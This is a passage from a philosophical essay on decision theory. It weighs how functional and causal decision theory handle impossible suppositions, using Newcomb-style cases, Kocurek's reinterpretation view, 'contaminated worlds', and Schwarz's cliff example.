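MacAskill complained that if we gradually make a lesion more like a predictor, some tiny physical change must, implausibly, switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. When an arrow is either present or absent, the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000. In pragmatic FDT, this advantage can rise smoothly with q, so the advice changes only where the two options are about equally good. Small changes can switch the advice in this way in any theory that maximises expected utility.

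The tests show that the copy and Fiona's function agree across many inputs. They don't prove that the copy *would have* chosen differently if Fiona's function had returned something else, but the agent treats the agreement as dependence. The proposal is therefore a rule for drawing arrows, and someone who thinks a further fact should determine where the arrows go will find it arbitrary. But it does provide a rule that can be followed, which equation (4) lacked.

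It gives Fred a less complete answer. He chooses a whole policy, so he can decide to leave the $1,000 in the transparent box *and* keep his wages. In D's original story, where Alice had read about the boxes, he keeps the $9. In Schwarz's version, Alice worked out the answer to Fred's own problem, and the result depends on when he carries out the first step. If he does it on Friday, with $20 in his wallet, CDT gives him $20. Giving back the $9 would leave him with $11, so no match can make that better. If he does it on Monday, before she pays him, he would expect CDT to get him only $10, because Alice would foresee that he would keep the money. A policy of giving it back is then worth 10 + q dollars, which is better for any q above zero. The four steps don't specify which day to use. Fiona has the same difficulty with two full transparent boxes, where b is 1 if she works out CDT's value after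 looking.

### Reinterpreting FDT, or ruling out contradictions

Kocurek approaches the graph through the meaning of words. He suggests that someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 considers other interpretations of the symbols that would make this true, and checks what else would be true under them. This makes it less mysterious that we can reason about impossible things, since we are used to thinking about what words might have meant. But he grants that there are vastly many interpretations and that context determines which ones are reasonable.

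Fred could reinterpret "FDT" as a rule that makes a single exception for his wages, or as one that also treats the transparent boxes differently. FDT lets him keep the money either way. Fiona can reinterpret only the name of her own function, or the name of the copy's function too. So Kocurek has explained what Fred and Fiona might be doing when they suppose something impossible, but not which reinterpretation they should use.

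He mentions two other kinds of theory from philosophers. One ranks impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours. The other extends causal diagrams to include facts that couldn't have been otherwise, much as Fiona's graph does. He doubts that any single ranking or graph works in every case, and suggests that artificial agents might use machine learning to find which ones earn the most utility in typical situations.

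This would give Fiona a graph, but which graph she learns depends on how someone chooses to score her during training. In the version of Bomb with a $1,000 fine, if her score includes everyone the predictor makes a forecast about, she will learn a graph with an arrow to the box and take Left. If it includes only people who have already seen the fine, she will learn a graph without the arrow and take Right. Choosing how to score her therefore already assumes an answer to the dispute about Bomb.

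*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the fact that anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two makes everything provable, including 0 = 1. The essay calls such a world contaminated. A world in which FDT makes its actual recommendation is clean, because 0 = 1 isn't provable there. If an agent could identify and discard the contaminated worlds, only FDT's actual recommendations would be left. Logicians use a similar idea to show that a set of axioms is consistent, by finding one formula that can't be derived from it.

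The essay describes this as speculative. Nobody has stated FDT as a formal system with axioms, and failing to prove that a world is clean doesn't show that it is contaminated. A more basic difficulty is that FDT recommends whatever comes out best when Fiona compares her hypotheticals, so it has no recommendation until she has compared them. If she discards all but one, she has nothing to compare. A foolish function that always returns "two boxes" would also pass the test, since the world in which it returns "two boxes" is clean.

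Fred would at least never have to imagine a smaller payment, because the only clean world is the one he lives in, where Alice paid him $20 and the near copy does what it actually does. But this doesn't tell him whether to give back the $9, since he would have to know what FDT recommends before he could tell which world was clean.

### Does causal decision theory have the same trouble?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT also asks agents to imagine something impossible. When Carl considers taking one box, they say, he imagines that his act is different while his decision function is the same. Schwarz replies that he knows of no causal decision theorist who says this. Carl can imagine that his decision function returned "one box" as well, without imagining a different forecast.

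Schwarz does raise a related worry about CDT in *Why would you do that?* (2019). Suppose you are afraid of heights and sensibly decide not to walk to the edge of a cliff. CDT compares this with what would have happened if you had gone, but it isn't obvious why you would have gone. If you had gone for a good reason, presumably you wouldn't have been afraid. Say the view is worth 10 to you and the fear −30. Going is worth −20 if you are afraid and 10 if you aren't, so if your fear disappears from the hypothetical, CDT wrongly recommends going.

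We could hold your fear fixed instead. You would then be walking towards the edge because of some glitch in your brain, and you would probably turn round in confusion and look for a doctor. Schwarz doesn't think we want to evaluate this case either. If we give each case some probability, we get both problems.

A commenter whom Schwarz addresses as Dmitri suggested that we hold certain background assumptions fixed whenever we suppose something. If Dmitri says that Bob wouldn't have noticed him wearing a pink shirt today, he is imagining that he put it on that morning, not that his shirt suddenly turned pink in front of Bob. Similarly, we could assume that your desires don't change when you choose, and that whatever reason you had for going to the cliff keeps you walking. Schwarz asked what happens if you had no reason to go. You would surely notice that you had made a bizarre mistake, unless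 you had lost the ability to reflect on what you were doing.

So Carl doesn't have a complete rule for what to hold fixed either. But this matters much less in the cases where he and Fiona disagree. The contents of box B are the same whether he imagines taking one box because of a glitch or because he has stopped caring about $1,000, so he still takes both. In Fred's place, he has been paid $20 whatever his motives are. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that even if CDT involved impossible suppositions, an agent using it would only have to ignore some odd features of an impossible world, whereas an agent using FDT has to know what other algorithms would do in it.

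Carl comes closest to Fred's problem if the world is deterministic. If acting differently would have required different laws of nature or a different distant past, and he keeps the laws fixed, he has to imagine another past. He might then have to ask whether Alice would still have paid him $20. Schwarz thinks every answer to this puzzle leads to trouble. Carl can still assume that Alice paid him if he imagines a tiny breach of the laws just before he acts, but he needs a reason to prefer that to a different past.

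In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT needs its graph as an input, just as CDT needs a causal graph. But Carl can test an arrow in his graph. To find out whether a switch controls a lamp, he can have somebody flip the switch and watch the lamp. Fiona can't test her function this way. If an engineer forces one of three identical autopilots to command a left turn, the other two carry on as before. The experiment shows no dependence between them because the engineer changed one machine's action without changing what the function returns.
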